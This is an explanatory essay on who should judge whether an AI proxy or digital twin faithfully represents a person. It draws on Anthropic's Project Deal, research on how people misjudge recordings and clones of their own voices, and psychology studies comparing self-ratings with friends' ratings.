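# Who should judge whether an AI proxy faithfully represents a person

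## What is an AI proxy, and what would make it faithful?

An AI proxy is an AI system that speaks, writes, chooses or bargains in the name of a particular person, called the represented person. A digital twin is an AI model built from one person's data to answer or behave as that person would. A company may use a digital twin as a proxy, but some proxies have little more than a short list of instructions, and some twins only answer researchers' survey questions and never act for anyone.

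Fidelity is how closely a proxy matches the person it represents in some stated respect. The person, people close to her, and outsiders who have never met her can all judge it, but they often disagree. How much to trust each of them depends a good deal on what they are judging.

The word "twin" comes from engineering, where fidelity is easier to check. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) traces the term from aerospace to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An engineering twin needs a virtual model of a physical system and a continuous stream of data from that system. A car dashboard that updates from sensors therefore qualifies, but a static three-dimensional model does not, however precise it is. Engineers can check such a twin by comparing the temperature it predicts with the temperature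 of the turbine, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for a person.

### Serving a person and replicating one

Two kinds of system act for people. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, distinguish "personalized" agents, which are tools customised for a user, from "personal" agents, which replicate the user's voice, reasoning and identity in conversation. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, draw much the same distinction for office work, using the example of a manager who needs a report for a recurring meeting. A personal work agent keeps track of what the meeting is for, chases missing figures before the deadline, and asks the manager when a decision is needed. Claude Duet, an experimental release of October 2026, works similarly, checking a user's connected applications and continuing delegated tasks while the user is away. But if the manager also wants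 to know what a particular trusted analyst would make of the new figures, the manager needs a digital twin of that analyst.

These jobs call for different tests. An agent can serve its user very well without writing like her. A twin of the analyst has to reach the same conclusions as the analyst, and may even have to repeat the analyst's mistakes. Two competent analysts can make different forecasts from the same records because they treat uncertainty differently. Xu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report agreement with the person's decisions separately from the quality of the work.

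Both kinds of system were in use in 2026. In August, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and answer a user's texts through Apple's Messages app (Moon, 2026, *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages*).

Meetings are another use. *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes several cases. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his interviews, public writing and internal communications, and more than 1,000 employees can now try ideas on it before bringing them to him. The marketing chief of Wasabi, a cloud storage company, could not attend a board meeting, so he "presented" through a video of his AI avatar. Job interviews may be next. In *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin*, Stoller (2026) reports that the head of Eightfold AI, a recruiting-software company, wants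 to change the recruiter's first screening interview.

The best-documented case of bargaining is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment with 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each agent then had $100 to spend in an office marketplace, and no human approved the deals. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and swapped them.

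### Four things fidelity can mean

A proxy has fidelity of manner when it sounds like the person, matching their vocabulary, punctuation, emoji and message length. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one of them, using ten years of his messages, and his friends chatted with it without knowing what it was. One friend's remark afterwards suggests that it matched his manner but not his behaviour in the same chat: it "sounded like" him, "but he'd be more proactive on things".

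Fidelity of behaviour means predicting what the person would do. One agent in Project Deal bought the man it represented the same model of snowboard he already owned. The choice matched his taste remarkably well, but it was a poor prediction of his next purchase, since hardly anyone buys the same board twice.

Annoni and colleagues argue against requiring a proxy to predict the exact reply a person would have given on a particular occasion. People's replies vary with their recent conversations and physical state, and in most cases nobody could verify what the reply would have been. A fairer standard is that the proxy follow the person's usual pattern. But, as they also note, people change, so a model whose training ended last year may be faithful to opinions the person has since dropped.

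A person's values also differ from their behaviour, because people often act against their values. For example, a man who means to drink less may regularly order a third glass. A proxy that orders for him matches his behaviour if it asks for the third glass and his values if it stops at two. He might well be pleased with the proxy that stops at two, even though he would have ordered a third. Endorsement is the represented person's acceptance of what a proxy said or did, whether or not they would have done the same. It is some evidence about the person's values, but much weaker evidence about their behaviour.

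Finally, a proxy can be faithful by following its instructions. One participant in Project Deal wanted to come across to coworkers as nice, while another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". A third, Rowan, asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and Rowan's agent haggled over a folding bike in character, wiping away a tear. The agent followed Rowan's instructions, though presumably nobody in the office mistook its messages for Rowan's own writing.

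A proxy may follow its instructions, but those instructions may not be good. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, or on its price after controlling for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. An instruction also doesn't determine whether the proxy has legal authority to bind the person.

### What the twin metaphor asks for

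"Twin" suggests a stronger likeness than any of these, and Annoni and colleagues try to say how strong by starting from an ambiguity in the word "same". Two children can have the same bicycle, meaning two bicycles of one model, and the same mother, meaning one woman. A twin is the same as its original only in the way the bicycles are. The likeness need not be perfect, since identical twins differ in many ways. On their account, the metaphor requires "strong similarity", and they offer three readings of what has to be similar.

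On the behaviourist reading, faithfulness depends only on the system's output. The person, or others who know her well enough, must be able to recognise both the style and the content of its replies as ones that could plausibly be hers.

On the representational reading, the system behind the replies must also have access to the facts, memories and experiences that made the person who she is, and it must act as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. For example, a model trained only on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work might produce new arguments in his style, but it would have nothing of his passion for photography or his friendships. A faithful proxy must also be right for the right reasons. If it inferred that Parfit liked taking photographs from the fact that many people of his background do, it would be correct about him by accident.

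The phenomenal reading also requires consciousness. A phenomenal twin of Parfit would have to experience a conversation roughly as Parfit did.

Annoni and colleagues conclude that current personalised LLMs fail on all three readings. Their case is weakest on the behaviourist reading, where their only empirical evidence is a 2024 study in which experts and blog readers could largely tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from those of a model fine-tuned on his writings. Models have improved a great deal since, so that result is weak evidence of what a twin built now could do. Their objection to the representational reading has held up better, because most of a person's life is never written down and a stronger model does not recover what is missing.

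These readings do not correspond exactly to the four senses of fidelity. The behaviourist reading combines manner and behaviour, because a reply has both style and content. The representational reading covers values, since it requires the same principles in every setting. None of the readings covers instructions, because a twin as such, unlike a proxy, has nobody to obey. Nobody can tell whether a proxy meets the phenomenal reading by looking at its messages, so arguments about who should judge a proxy are mostly about its output.

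### Who judges, and against what

There are three kinds of judge: the represented person, a close other and a third party. A close other is a friend, relative, partner or colleague who knows the person well. A third party is someone or something with no personal tie to the person, such as a stranger, an expert or an automated judge (often another AI model that scores the output).

To find out which judge is most accurate, a researcher needs an independent standard against which to check each verdict. Suppose researchers build an AI twin of a woman, ask it fifty questions, and count an answer as correct whenever she says it is what she would do. They then ask her and her brother to mark the fifty answers, and compare their marks with that standard. If she is consistent, she scores fifty out of fifty. Her brother loses a point every time he disagrees with her, even when he has seen her do what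 she says she would not do. The study appears to show that she knows herself best, but its design allowed no other result because her own report was the standard. Friends would have the same advantage if recognition by friends were the standard.

Annoni and colleagues face this problem when they ask who must recognise a twin's output. Ideally, they write, the person would examine it and recognise it as something she could have said and would be willing to endorse. But this is impossible if she has died, and living people differ in how readily they accept a sentence as their own. So they propose a variation on the Turing test, in which people familiar with the person try to tell her messages from the twin's. Wellyanto and colleagues use a similar test, with an imitator and the genuine person in the same chat. In both designs, the criterion is who actually wrote the message, which neither the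 person nor her friends get to decide. These tests can therefore show whether a friend was fooled, but not whether the person would stand behind the words.

Project Deal still gives a good reason to want some outside criterion. In two of its four parallel markets, Anthropic randomly assigned participants' agents to a stronger or a weaker model without telling the participants. For the same item, a seller with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average and a buyer paid $2.45 less, in a marketplace where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 for the stronger model and 4.06 for the weaker on a seven-point scale where 4 was the balanced middle. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one of these markets and the stronger in the other, 11 preferred what the weaker one had got them. Prices measure how well an agent served someone, not how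 closely it resembled them. Still, these participants were judging their own proxies, and they missed a difference that was visible in the prices.

The right criterion depends on the kind of fidelity being judged. A researcher can check a proxy's manner against messages the person really sent, and check whether it followed instructions by comparing the text of the order with a log of what the proxy did. Its behaviour can be compared with what the person went on to do or, failing that, with a record of her past answers, which has problems of its own. Values are harder to check because no log of them exists, and a person's considered word about what she cares about may be part of what makes the answer right, rather than just evidence for it. Giving her the last word is therefore easier to defend for values than for manner.

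### A declined invitation

In a hypothetical case, Ruth's proxy answers an invitation to a Thursday planning meeting: "Thank you so much for including me! I'll have to miss this one, but I'd love to see the notes." Ruth reads it and says, "I would never write that." An old friend reads it and says, "Exactly like her." Ruth's calendar shows that she accepted 17 of her last 20 similar invitations.

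The friend is talking about manner: the effusive thanks, the exclamation mark and the request for notes. She may not know how often Ruth goes to planning meetings. The calendar shows only Ruth's behaviour. Ruth usually accepts, so a refusal was a poor guess, but she has refused three times. The calendar can't show whether she would have refused again this Thursday, or why she accepted the other invitations. The friend and the calendar do not contradict each other, because the proxy may well have sounded like Ruth while making a decision she rarely makes.

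Ruth's own remark is the hardest to classify because it could mean three things. Taken literally, it is about her wording, and she could be wrong about that, since her sent mail may contain a dozen notes with the same exclamation mark. She may instead mean that she would have gone to the meeting, which her calendar supports. Or she may mean that she cares about turning up when colleagues ask her to and does not want a refusal sent in her name. In that case she is speaking about her values and withholding her endorsement, and neither her friend's ear for her style nor a count of past meetings can prove her wrong. Someone would have to ask her which she meant.

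None of the three verdicts is about Ruth's instructions. If she told the proxy on Monday to keep Thursday free, then it did what she asked by declining, however much she dislikes its wording.

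## Why do people misjudge recordings of themselves?

Ruth may be wrong about how she writes, and her sent mail could show it. People are often wrong about how they sound, too. Someone may wince at their own voice message when nobody else in the room hears anything odd. The psychologist Susan Hughes explains in *Why the Sound of Your Voice Makes You Cringe* (Nemo, 2021) that people tend to find their recorded voices high-pitched or awkward.

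People misjudge recordings of their own voices partly for physical reasons, which makes the voice an unusually clear case of a person misjudging a copy of her own manner. This misjudgment also matters in practice because some proxies talk. A voice clone is an AI-generated copy of someone's voice that can speak sentences the person never said.

### Two routes to the ear

A speaker hears her own voice through the air, as other people do, but her skull also carries its vibrations directly to her inner ear. According to Neuroscience News' *Why Do We Hate the Sound of Our Own Voices?*, this second route appears to boost the lower frequencies, so she hears a deeper and richer voice than anyone else does. A microphone picks up only the sound in the air, so the recording lacks the bass that her skull normally adds. Her friends notice no difference because they have only ever heard her voice through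 the air.

Kimura and Yotsumoto (2018), in *Auditory traits of "own voice"*, point out that microphone position and audio equipment also alter the sound of a recording. But a proxy speaks to other people, so its voice should be judged against what they hear when the person talks, and a decent recording is much closer to that than what the person hears while speaking.

Kimura and Yotsumoto tested whether adding back the missing bass would be enough for people to recognise their own recorded voices. They recorded ten Japanese students saying short words and compared five versions of each student's recordings. One was the raw recording, and three used filters that earlier researchers had proposed for imitating the voice people hear when they speak. The students made the fifth themselves by adjusting the pitch, vibrato and frequency range until it sounded right. In each of two sessions on different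 days, they heard the versions in pairs and chose the one more like their own voice 400 times.

Only two of the ten students chose the raw recording as most like their own voice. The other eight preferred modified versions, but no single filter would have satisfied them all. Only two preferred the version they had adjusted themselves, and Kimura and Yotsumoto suspect that the controls confused and tired the students. Still, their choices were fairly steady, and six of the ten put the same versions first and last on both days. Each student apparently had a stable idea of how they sounded. The experimenters could not check whether that idea was correct, because they had no recording of what a student hears while speaking.

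A person's idea of how their own voice sounds may be less stable when the surroundings change. In *Neural representations of own-voice in the human auditory cortex* (Hosaka, Kimura and Yotsumoto, 2021), 17 people rated the same five kinds of voice in a soundproof room and again in a brain scanner. Six rated the raw recording as most like themselves in the soundproof room, but only three did in the scanner, and eight changed their top choice. The paper mentions noise, earplugs and lying down as possible reasons. A person who approves their voice clone on good headphones might well object to it over a phone line.

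In *Bone conduction facilitates self-other voice discrimination*, Orepic, Kannape and colleagues (2023) used actual bone conduction instead of imitating it with a filter. They recorded people saying "ah" and blended half a second of each recording with another person's "ah" in six proportions, from 15% to 85% of the participant's own voice. Participants decided whether each blend sounded more like themselves or the other person. They heard some blocks of trials through the air and others through a headset that sends vibrations through the bones of the head.

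In the first study, 16 people were better at telling their own voice from a stranger's when they used the bone headset. Another 16 did the same task with an acquaintance's voice in place of their own, and the headset made no significant difference. In a larger study of 52 people, who came in pairs of friends, the headset again helped people tell their own voice from a friend's or a stranger's, but not the friend's voice from the stranger's. Orepic and colleagues think that the feel of the vibration matters as well as the deeper sound. They argue that if only the sound mattered, friends' voices should have become harder to recognise through bone, since nobody is used to hearing friends that way.

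In the first study, the headset's advantage disappeared when participants had heard an unblended recording of their own voice just before the task. It seems people can quickly learn, or at least be reminded, what they sound like on a recording. Anyone who asks someone to judge a clone of their voice should therefore play them a real recording first, so that they compare the clone with what other people hear.

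Orepic and colleagues also tested whether the 52 people could recognise their own voices without any blending. On average, they recognised their own voice in 79% of trials, and claimed the friend's voice as their own in 17% and the stranger's in 13%. Nine of them missed their own voice more than half the time. The more often people missed their own voice, the more often they tended to claim the friend's (a correlation of 0.67), but missing their own voice was not significantly linked to claiming the stranger's.

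People usually recognize their own voice better than they can from half a second of "ah", which gives them very little information. Kirk and Cunningham (2024), in *Listen to yourself! Prioritization of self‐associated and own voice cues*, asked people to match voices to the labels "you", "friend" and "stranger". Participants responded faster and more accurately to their own voice, even when the experimenters had assigned it to the friend or the stranger. In ordinary life, then, people generally know that a recording is theirs but think it sounds wrong.

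### Favouring a voice one does not recognise

For *I like my voice better* (Hughes and Harrison, 2013), Hughes and her colleague Marissa Harrison asked 80 men and women to rate the attractiveness of recordings of people counting from one to ten. They did not tell the participants that their own recordings were included, according to Business Standard's *People find their own voice more attractive*. Although many people dislike recordings of themselves, the participants rated their own voices as more attractive than other people rated them, according to Newswise's *Hate the Sound of Your Voice*. Hughes and Harrison call this "vocal implicit egotism".

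Attractiveness has no outside criterion, so it is hard to say whether these people were mistaken or the other raters were too harsh. Pronunciation is easier to check. In *My English sounds better than yours*, Mitterer, Eger and Reinisch (2020) had people grade their own pronunciation without realising it. They recorded 24 German women reading 60 English sentences, then lowered the pitch and resonances so that the speakers sounded like men but kept their accents. Three phonetically trained Germans ranked the accents, and a British speaker checked a subset of the sentences.

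About six weeks after the recording session, each woman returned and graded the pronunciation of four disguised speakers on a scale from 1 (good) to 6 (poor). One was herself, and the other three came from different quarters of the ranking so that everybody heard a similar range of accents.

The women judged other people well. Eighteen of the 24 put the other three speakers in exactly the order the experts' ranking predicted. But they gave their own disguised voices a better average grade (2.09) than everyone else's (2.59, where lower is better). Differences in skill cannot explain this, because other women graded the same recordings. The bias was large enough for a speaker of average ability to think herself better than three out of four of her peers.

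Only three of the women said afterwards that they had recognised themselves, and one of them thought every voice in a follow-up task was hers. Excluding these three did not change the result. The disguise was still imperfect, because when Mitterer and colleagues asked how much each voice sounded like the listener's own, with 1 meaning "a lot", the women gave their own voices an average of 2.00 and the others 3.25. They also graded other speakers more generously when they thought those speakers sounded like them.

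That generosity towards similar voices suggests that familiarity is part of the cause. Mitterer and colleagues suggest that people come to like what they hear often, and that they find their own accent easier to understand. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanism underlying the self‐enhancement effect of voice attractiveness evaluation*, conclude that familiarity contributes, and so does a general tendency to see oneself in a good light, which can work without a person's awareness.

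People can dislike a recording of themselves when they recognise it, yet favour one when they do not. A woman who knows that a recording is hers compares it with the voice she hears in her head and notices what is missing. If she does not know, she has no reason to compare them, and the rhythms and vowels she has heard all her life just sound pleasant or correct.

Another experiment by Kimura and Yotsumoto fits the first half of this account. Twelve students rated altered and unaltered recordings of their own voices. The less a recording felt like themselves, the eerier and less familiar they found it, with correlations of about 0.8. But the whole account combines results from different groups of people doing different tasks. A stricter test would have the same people rate one recording before and after learning whose voice it was.

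These two errors bias someone judging a proxy in opposite directions. She may reject a good copy of her voice because it lacks the bass that only she hears. But if a system copies her accent and intonation without her noticing, she may think it speaks unusually well.

### From recordings to voice clones

Developers make voice clones from recordings, so even a perfect clone should sound wrong to its owner for the same reason a recording does. When she says "that isn't me", she may have noticed a real fault in the clone or only the missing bass, and we can't tell which from her remark alone.

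*It's not a representation of me* (2025), a study of accent bias in voice-cloning services, partly deals with this misjudgment. Twenty-six people listened to their original recording, then to clones of their voice from two services, and rated each clone's accuracy from 1% to 100%. Hearing the recording first gave them the right thing to compare the clones with. But the researchers also labelled the clones, and people who know a machine is speaking may listen harder for mistakes.

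Accent is still a good reason to ask the person whose voice it is. If a service gives a Glaswegian speaker American vowels, the speaker is right to complain, and the complaint isn't an effect of bone conduction.

When people react to a clone of their own voice, they can also be reacting to what it says. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) had ten people listen to motivational messages in clones of their own voices before exercising, every day for a week. Many found the audio funny or distracting. The voice may have been part of the reason, but a chatbot wrote the messages, and a pep talk in one's own voice would probably seem odd even if the copy were flawless.

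A clone also talks while its owner is silent, which may make it feel less like her own voice. In *Perceiving a Stranger's Voice as Being One's Own*, Zheng, MacDonald and colleagues (2011) had people speak while hearing a stranger say the same words in time with them, and the speakers heard the stranger's voice as a modified version of their own. The illusion broke when the playback stopped matching their words. It may depend on actually speaking. When Kimura and Yotsumoto had students silently mouth the words they were hearing, it made little difference to which recordings the students thought were most like them.

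Sometimes people do not recognise their clone. Kuch, Heisler and colleagues had participants talk to an android robot that spoke in three voices, one of them cloned from the participant. Most did not recognise the clone until the researchers told them about it. They liked the robot more with the cloned voice than with one that resembled neither them nor the robot, which looks like the hidden favouritism that Hughes and Harrison found. However, they also preferred a voice chosen to suit the robot's appearance over the mismatched one, so the clone may just have been less jarring than the mismatched voice.

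Strangers do not have the bone conduction problem, but they make other mistakes. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of clips to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. The speakers were 100 public figures, although in most trials the listener could not pick the speaker's name from a short list. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be different people in 41% of responses.

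Listeners also made mistakes with genuine recordings. Given two real recordings of one speaker, they heard two different people in 31% of responses. A person's voice varies from one recording to another, and strangers often mistake that variation for a change of speaker. Replacing the second real recording with a clone added only about ten percentage points to the error. Individual listeners agreed with the majority of the others on 73% of pairs on average, so one stranger's judgment of a clone is unreliable.

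Listeners were more easily convinced by clones in an earlier study, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024). The median listener judged a clone and a real clip to be the same person in 83.3% of trials, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11.1% for two similar-sounding speakers. These figures are hard to compare with Tang and Groh's because the two studies used different recordings and clones. In both studies, though, a clone should be judged by how far it falls short of another genuine recording, since even genuine recordings do not always convince people.

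A voice clone can also pass for its owner and still make a different impression. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners rated clones as more dominant than human voices, at 49.4 against 44.0 on average, but not as significantly more trustworthy. The difference is modest, but a manager might still want to know if her clone sounds slightly bossier than she does. She would do better to ask people who have never met her than to judge the clone herself.

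The people close to someone may be the best judges of whether a clone sounds like that person. They know the voice as others hear it, and they have heard it tired, cheerful and annoyed. Tang and Groh cite earlier research in which listeners who knew a speaker were less likely to mistake two recordings of that person for two different people.

People who know a speaker also seem to notice faults in a clone of that speaker's voice. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), people commented on a character that spoke in the cloned voice of someone they knew. They often acknowledged the similarity but stressed the differences. This is weak evidence because the comments were open-ended, and many were about the character's stiff face instead.

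Faces may raise a problem similar to that of the missing bass. Hosaka and colleagues note that people see their own faces only in photographs or reversed in mirrors. A video avatar normally shows a person's face unreversed, as friends see it, so that person may find it slightly off for reasons unrelated to its quality. The effect could well be weaker for faces than for voices, since people with phones have seen many photographs of themselves.

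### Voices for people who cannot speak

Someone with motor neurone disease can record her voice while she still has it, so that a speech device can later speak for her using a copy. This is called voice banking. When she first hears the copy, her husband may recognise it at once, while to her it sounds like the recordings she never liked. He is the better judge of how closely it matches the voice he used to hear, though she may want more from it than a match.

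Users of speech devices seem to want more from a voice than acoustic fit. *When voices can be cloned* describes research in which they also judged AI-generated voices by whether the voices reflected their language and culture and gave them a sense of belonging, self-recognition and agency.

Kirk and Cunningham give the example of DC, a young man with cerebral palsy who struggled with his device's robotic voice. He appealed for volunteers with his family's regional accent, and the voice he found, which was another person's, reportedly let him "thrive now he finally has his own identity". DC's endorsement showed that the voice was right for him. No comparison with recordings of him could have shown this, because it depended on how he wanted other people to hear him.

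### Sound, choices and values

Bone conduction explains only errors about sound. When Ruth reads a message that her proxy wrote, she sees the same words as everybody else. She could still be wrong about whether she writes that way, but for another reason, such as not remembering how often she uses exclamation marks.

The accent experiment is harder to dismiss. If familiarity and a good opinion of oneself can raise the grade people give their own pronunciation, they might also affect how people judge their own prose or predict their own behaviour. But the 24 women graded only spoken English, so the experiment gives a reason to test for a similar bias in judgments of text and behaviour but doesn't show that one exists.

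People's mistakes about how they sound give even less reason to think they are mistaken about their values. Suppose that a proxy phones a charity in a clone of a woman's voice and pledges £500. She listens to the call afterwards and objects that she does not sound like that and does not want to support that charity. Her sister could answer the first objection by playing an old voicemail, but the voicemail would not show whether she wants to support the charity.

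## Who knows a person's behaviour better, the person or their friends?

Without her calendar, Ruth would have to recall how often she goes to planning meetings, and her old friend would have to guess. Although most people would trust Ruth more because she would be recalling her own experience, she might remember herself as more obliging than she is, much as the women in the accent experiment rated their own English too highly.

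Psychologists ask people and their friends to rate the same behaviour, then measure it independently to see whose ratings are more accurate. These studies did not involve AI proxies, but they are relevant because anyone who says "she would never do that" is relying on an idea of what the person usually does, and the studies test how accurate such ideas are.

### What people expect

*Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) makes the most direct comparison. The two psychologists first asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how well they expected people to predict behaviour. For each of 25 everyday activities, such as reading, arguing and watching television, the residents rated on a seven-point scale how accurately people can predict how much they do it themselves and how much others they know well do it.

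The 61 residents rated the self higher for all 25 behaviours. The gap averaged 0.99 standard deviations, very large by the usual conventions in psychology. It was widest for spending time alone (5.80 against 3.43) and close to zero for laughing. Research assistants had recruited the residents from their own friends, classmates and relatives, so they were not a cross-section of the public, but their answers are hardly surprising.

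### Four days of recordings

Vazire and Mehl then tested whether the residents were right. Eighty undergraduates, most of them 18 years old, rated how much they did each activity compared with the average person. Each also named three informants, people who knew them well, if possible their closest friend, a parent and a romantic partner. The informants sent in 182 ratings, mostly from friends and parents.

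For the next four days, from Friday afternoon to Tuesday night, the students carried a small recorder with a microphone on the collar. It switched on for 30 seconds every twelve and a half minutes, and they could not tell when. Each student produced an average of about 300 usable recordings. Ten research assistants listened to them and noted whether the student was talking, laughing, in class and so on. How much a student did something was measured by the share of their recordings in which they did it. Some activities were dropped, for example because students took the recorder off to sleep or play sports, which left 20 for the analysis.

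Vazire and Mehl measured each judge's accuracy by the correlation, across people, between the judge's ratings and measured behaviour (the "accuracy correlation"). If the students who said they watched the most television really did watch the most, and so on down to the least, the correlation for television would be close to 1. If the ratings were unrelated to the recordings, it would be about 0.

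The students' own ratings had an average accuracy of 0.26 across the 20 activities, and so did the informants' ratings when averaged together for each student. Averaging several people's ratings tends to cancel out their individual mistakes, which might have given the informants an unfair advantage. Vazire and Mehl therefore repeated the analysis using only the friend who had known each student longest, and the average accuracy was still 0.23.

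The two groups were not equally good at the same things, as these accuracy correlations for eight of the activities show:

| Activity | Student's own rating | Informants' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Listening to music | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Talking on the phone | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Being with other people | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Being outdoors | 0.11 | 0.05 |
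| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −0.06 | 0.25 |

Only three of the 20 differences were statistically significant. The students were more accurate about arguing, and the informants were more accurate about attending class and talking one-on-one. With 20 comparisons, chance alone should produce about one significant result. The result for arguing seems especially unreliable, because the research assistants heard arguments in only 0.2% of recordings, less than one per student.

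The result for attending class has more data behind it, about a dozen recordings per student. The students had almost no idea whether they went to class more than other people did, while their informants had some idea. This is odd, because many of the informants were relatives and friends from home who presumably never saw them go. Perhaps they inferred it from the student's character, as a mother might if she knows that her son is lazy.

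Some earlier studies found that people predict their own lives better than their friends do, but those studies checked the predictions against the person's own later reports, which favours the self. Using the recorder avoided this bias. If anything, the students had a slight advantage, because they rated themselves first and could then behave to match their ratings.

### Hidden traits and flattering ones

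Vazire later proposed a general account of who knows what about a person, called the self-other knowledge asymmetry (SOKA) model. It sorts personality traits by observability and evaluativeness. Observability is how much of a trait other people can see. Anxiety is low in observability because people can hide it, and talkativeness is high. Evaluativeness is how flattering or damning it is to have the trait. Intelligence is highly evaluative, and talkativeness is fairly neutral.

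The model predicts that people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, because they have information that nobody else has. It also predicts that others do better on highly evaluative traits, because a person has too much at stake to judge herself calmly. Vazire and Carlson likewise attribute the blind spots in people's views of themselves partly to a lack of information and partly to motivated distortion.

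Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, tested the model on 165 people. Each participant gave a self-rating, and four friends and up to four strangers from the participant's discussion group also rated them. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes the tasks researchers used to check the ratings. Participants took an IQ test. They held a group discussion without a leader, so that the researchers could see who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, in a cramped room in front of a camera and a stern experimenter. Coders later watched the speeches for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand and mouth movements.

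People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. People, their friends and even strangers were about equally accurate in judging talkativeness and assertiveness. Friends judged a person's intelligence and creativity more accurately than the person did.

People did better than their friends on anxiety even though nervous hands are visible, which might have been expected to favour observers, so the result is stronger than it may look. The result for self-esteem is less informative, because a person's own report of her self-esteem is close to being self-esteem itself. As Vazire remarks in *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010), someone who feels extraordinarily proud of who she is has high self-esteem whatever her friends think.

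In the same essay, Vazire also expected friends to judge overt behaviour, such as how assertive someone is, better than the person does, but they only did equally well. The person and her friends seem to be about equally good at judging plainly visible behaviour that nobody is ashamed or proud of, so it is too simple to say that people know their own thoughts and feelings while their friends know their behaviour.

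Vazire's *Knowing Others and Being Known* reports that people's ratings of their own intelligence had almost no relationship to their test scores. Vanity did not explain this, since some people underestimated themselves while others overestimated themselves, and friends often gave higher ratings than people gave themselves. The friends overrated nearly everybody, but they gave cleverer people higher ratings.

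An accuracy correlation rewards that kind of success because it depends only on how judges' ratings rise and fall from one person to another. If every friend added the same amount to their rating, the correlation would not change. Ruth's friend, however, is judging a proxy for only one person. If she overestimates Ruth's kindness, she may approve a proxy that is too kind, and her score in a study like this one would not reveal the problem.

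Vazire also gives an example of a disagreement in which both sides may be right. Laura calls herself shy, but her friends say she isn't. She probably enjoys company and talks a fair amount while worrying about what people think of her. She calls herself shy because of that worry, while her friends are going by how she talks. A proxy that chats happily to strangers would match her conversation but not her worry.

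### Tests on abilities

Tests of the model's second prediction have had mixed results. In *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018) tested 233 Austrian pupils aged about 14 and 215 aged about 18 on verbal, numerical and spatial intelligence, creativity, and skill at managing their own and other people's emotions. Pupils rated themselves on each ability, and two randomly chosen classmates also rated them.

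The results for verbal intelligence roughly matched the model's prediction. Classmates' ratings correlated with the test scores at 0.26 in the younger group and 0.28 in the older one, while the pupils' own ratings correlated at only 0.08 and 0.19. The results for creativity did not match, because these pupils judged their own creativity slightly better than their classmates did (0.34 against 0.22 in the younger group and 0.32 against 0.28 in the older), whereas in Vazire's study friends had judged it better. Both pupils and classmates judged numerical ability well.

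The biggest gaps were in the emotional skills. Pupils' ratings of how well they manage other people's emotions correlated with their scores at 0.46 and 0.48, compared with −0.01 and 0.19 for their classmates' ratings. This is strange if you expect classmates to notice how a pupil handles other people, and Neubauer and colleagues had expected both pupils and classmates to judge this ability well. Most of their predictions about the six abilities failed.

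Some of this may come from the study's design. Pupils rated themselves on each ability immediately after taking the test for it, while it was fresh in their minds. Classmates gave their ratings at the end of a session of nearly three hours. The emotional tests were also multiple-choice questions about the best response to a situation, so they measured what pupils would choose on paper rather than what they did in the playground. The classmates were chosen at random and were not necessarily close friends. Pupils rated their closeness to the people they were judging at a little over 3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

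The choice of judge seems to matter. Neubauer and Hofer (2022), in *Believing in one's abilities*, sum up this study and two later ones on the same six abilities, and conclude that romantic partners and friends were often more accurate than colleagues, classmates or strangers. Others still often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did, while people mostly still judged their own emotional skills better than others did. Manis (2022) reports that, in one of the later studies, romantic partners generally judged a person's abilities about as accurately as the person did.

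People's ratings of their own abilities are generally not very accurate. Neubauer and Hofer cite reviews covering about a century of research, in which self-ratings correlated at only about 0.3 with tests, school grades and trainers' assessments. That is close to the 0.26 that Vazire and Mehl found for everyday behaviour.

### What makes a friend a good judge

*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010), which combined results on 44,178 people from 263 separate samples, helps to explain why some friends are better judges than others. It relies on psychologist David Funder's account, in which an accurate judgment takes four steps. The person must do something that expresses the trait, and the judge must be in a position to see it, notice it, and interpret it correctly. A colleague who never sees someone at home fails at the second step, however perceptive he is.

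In one analysis, Connelly and Ones compared a single judge's rating of someone's personality with that person's own rating. For emotional stability, roughly how calm and unworried someone is, the average correlation was 0.43 for relatives, 0.33 for friends, 0.14 for work colleagues and 0.08 for strangers. For extraversion, the figures were 0.48, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.22.

Colleagues may see a person every working day, but their ratings of how worried she is agreed with her own little more than strangers' ratings did. Connelly and Ones conclude that seeing someone often helps, but that a judge needs to be personally close to her to improve substantially. Closeness helped most with traits that are hard to see. It made little difference for agreeableness, perhaps because ratings of agreeableness partly reflect how much the raters like the person.

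These figures measure agreement with the person, which is not the same as accuracy. A husband may agree with his wife about her patience because he has heard her describe herself as patient for twenty years. So Connelly and Ones also checked ratings against outcomes. Other people's ratings of someone's personality predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than the person's own ratings did, and added information that the self-ratings lacked.

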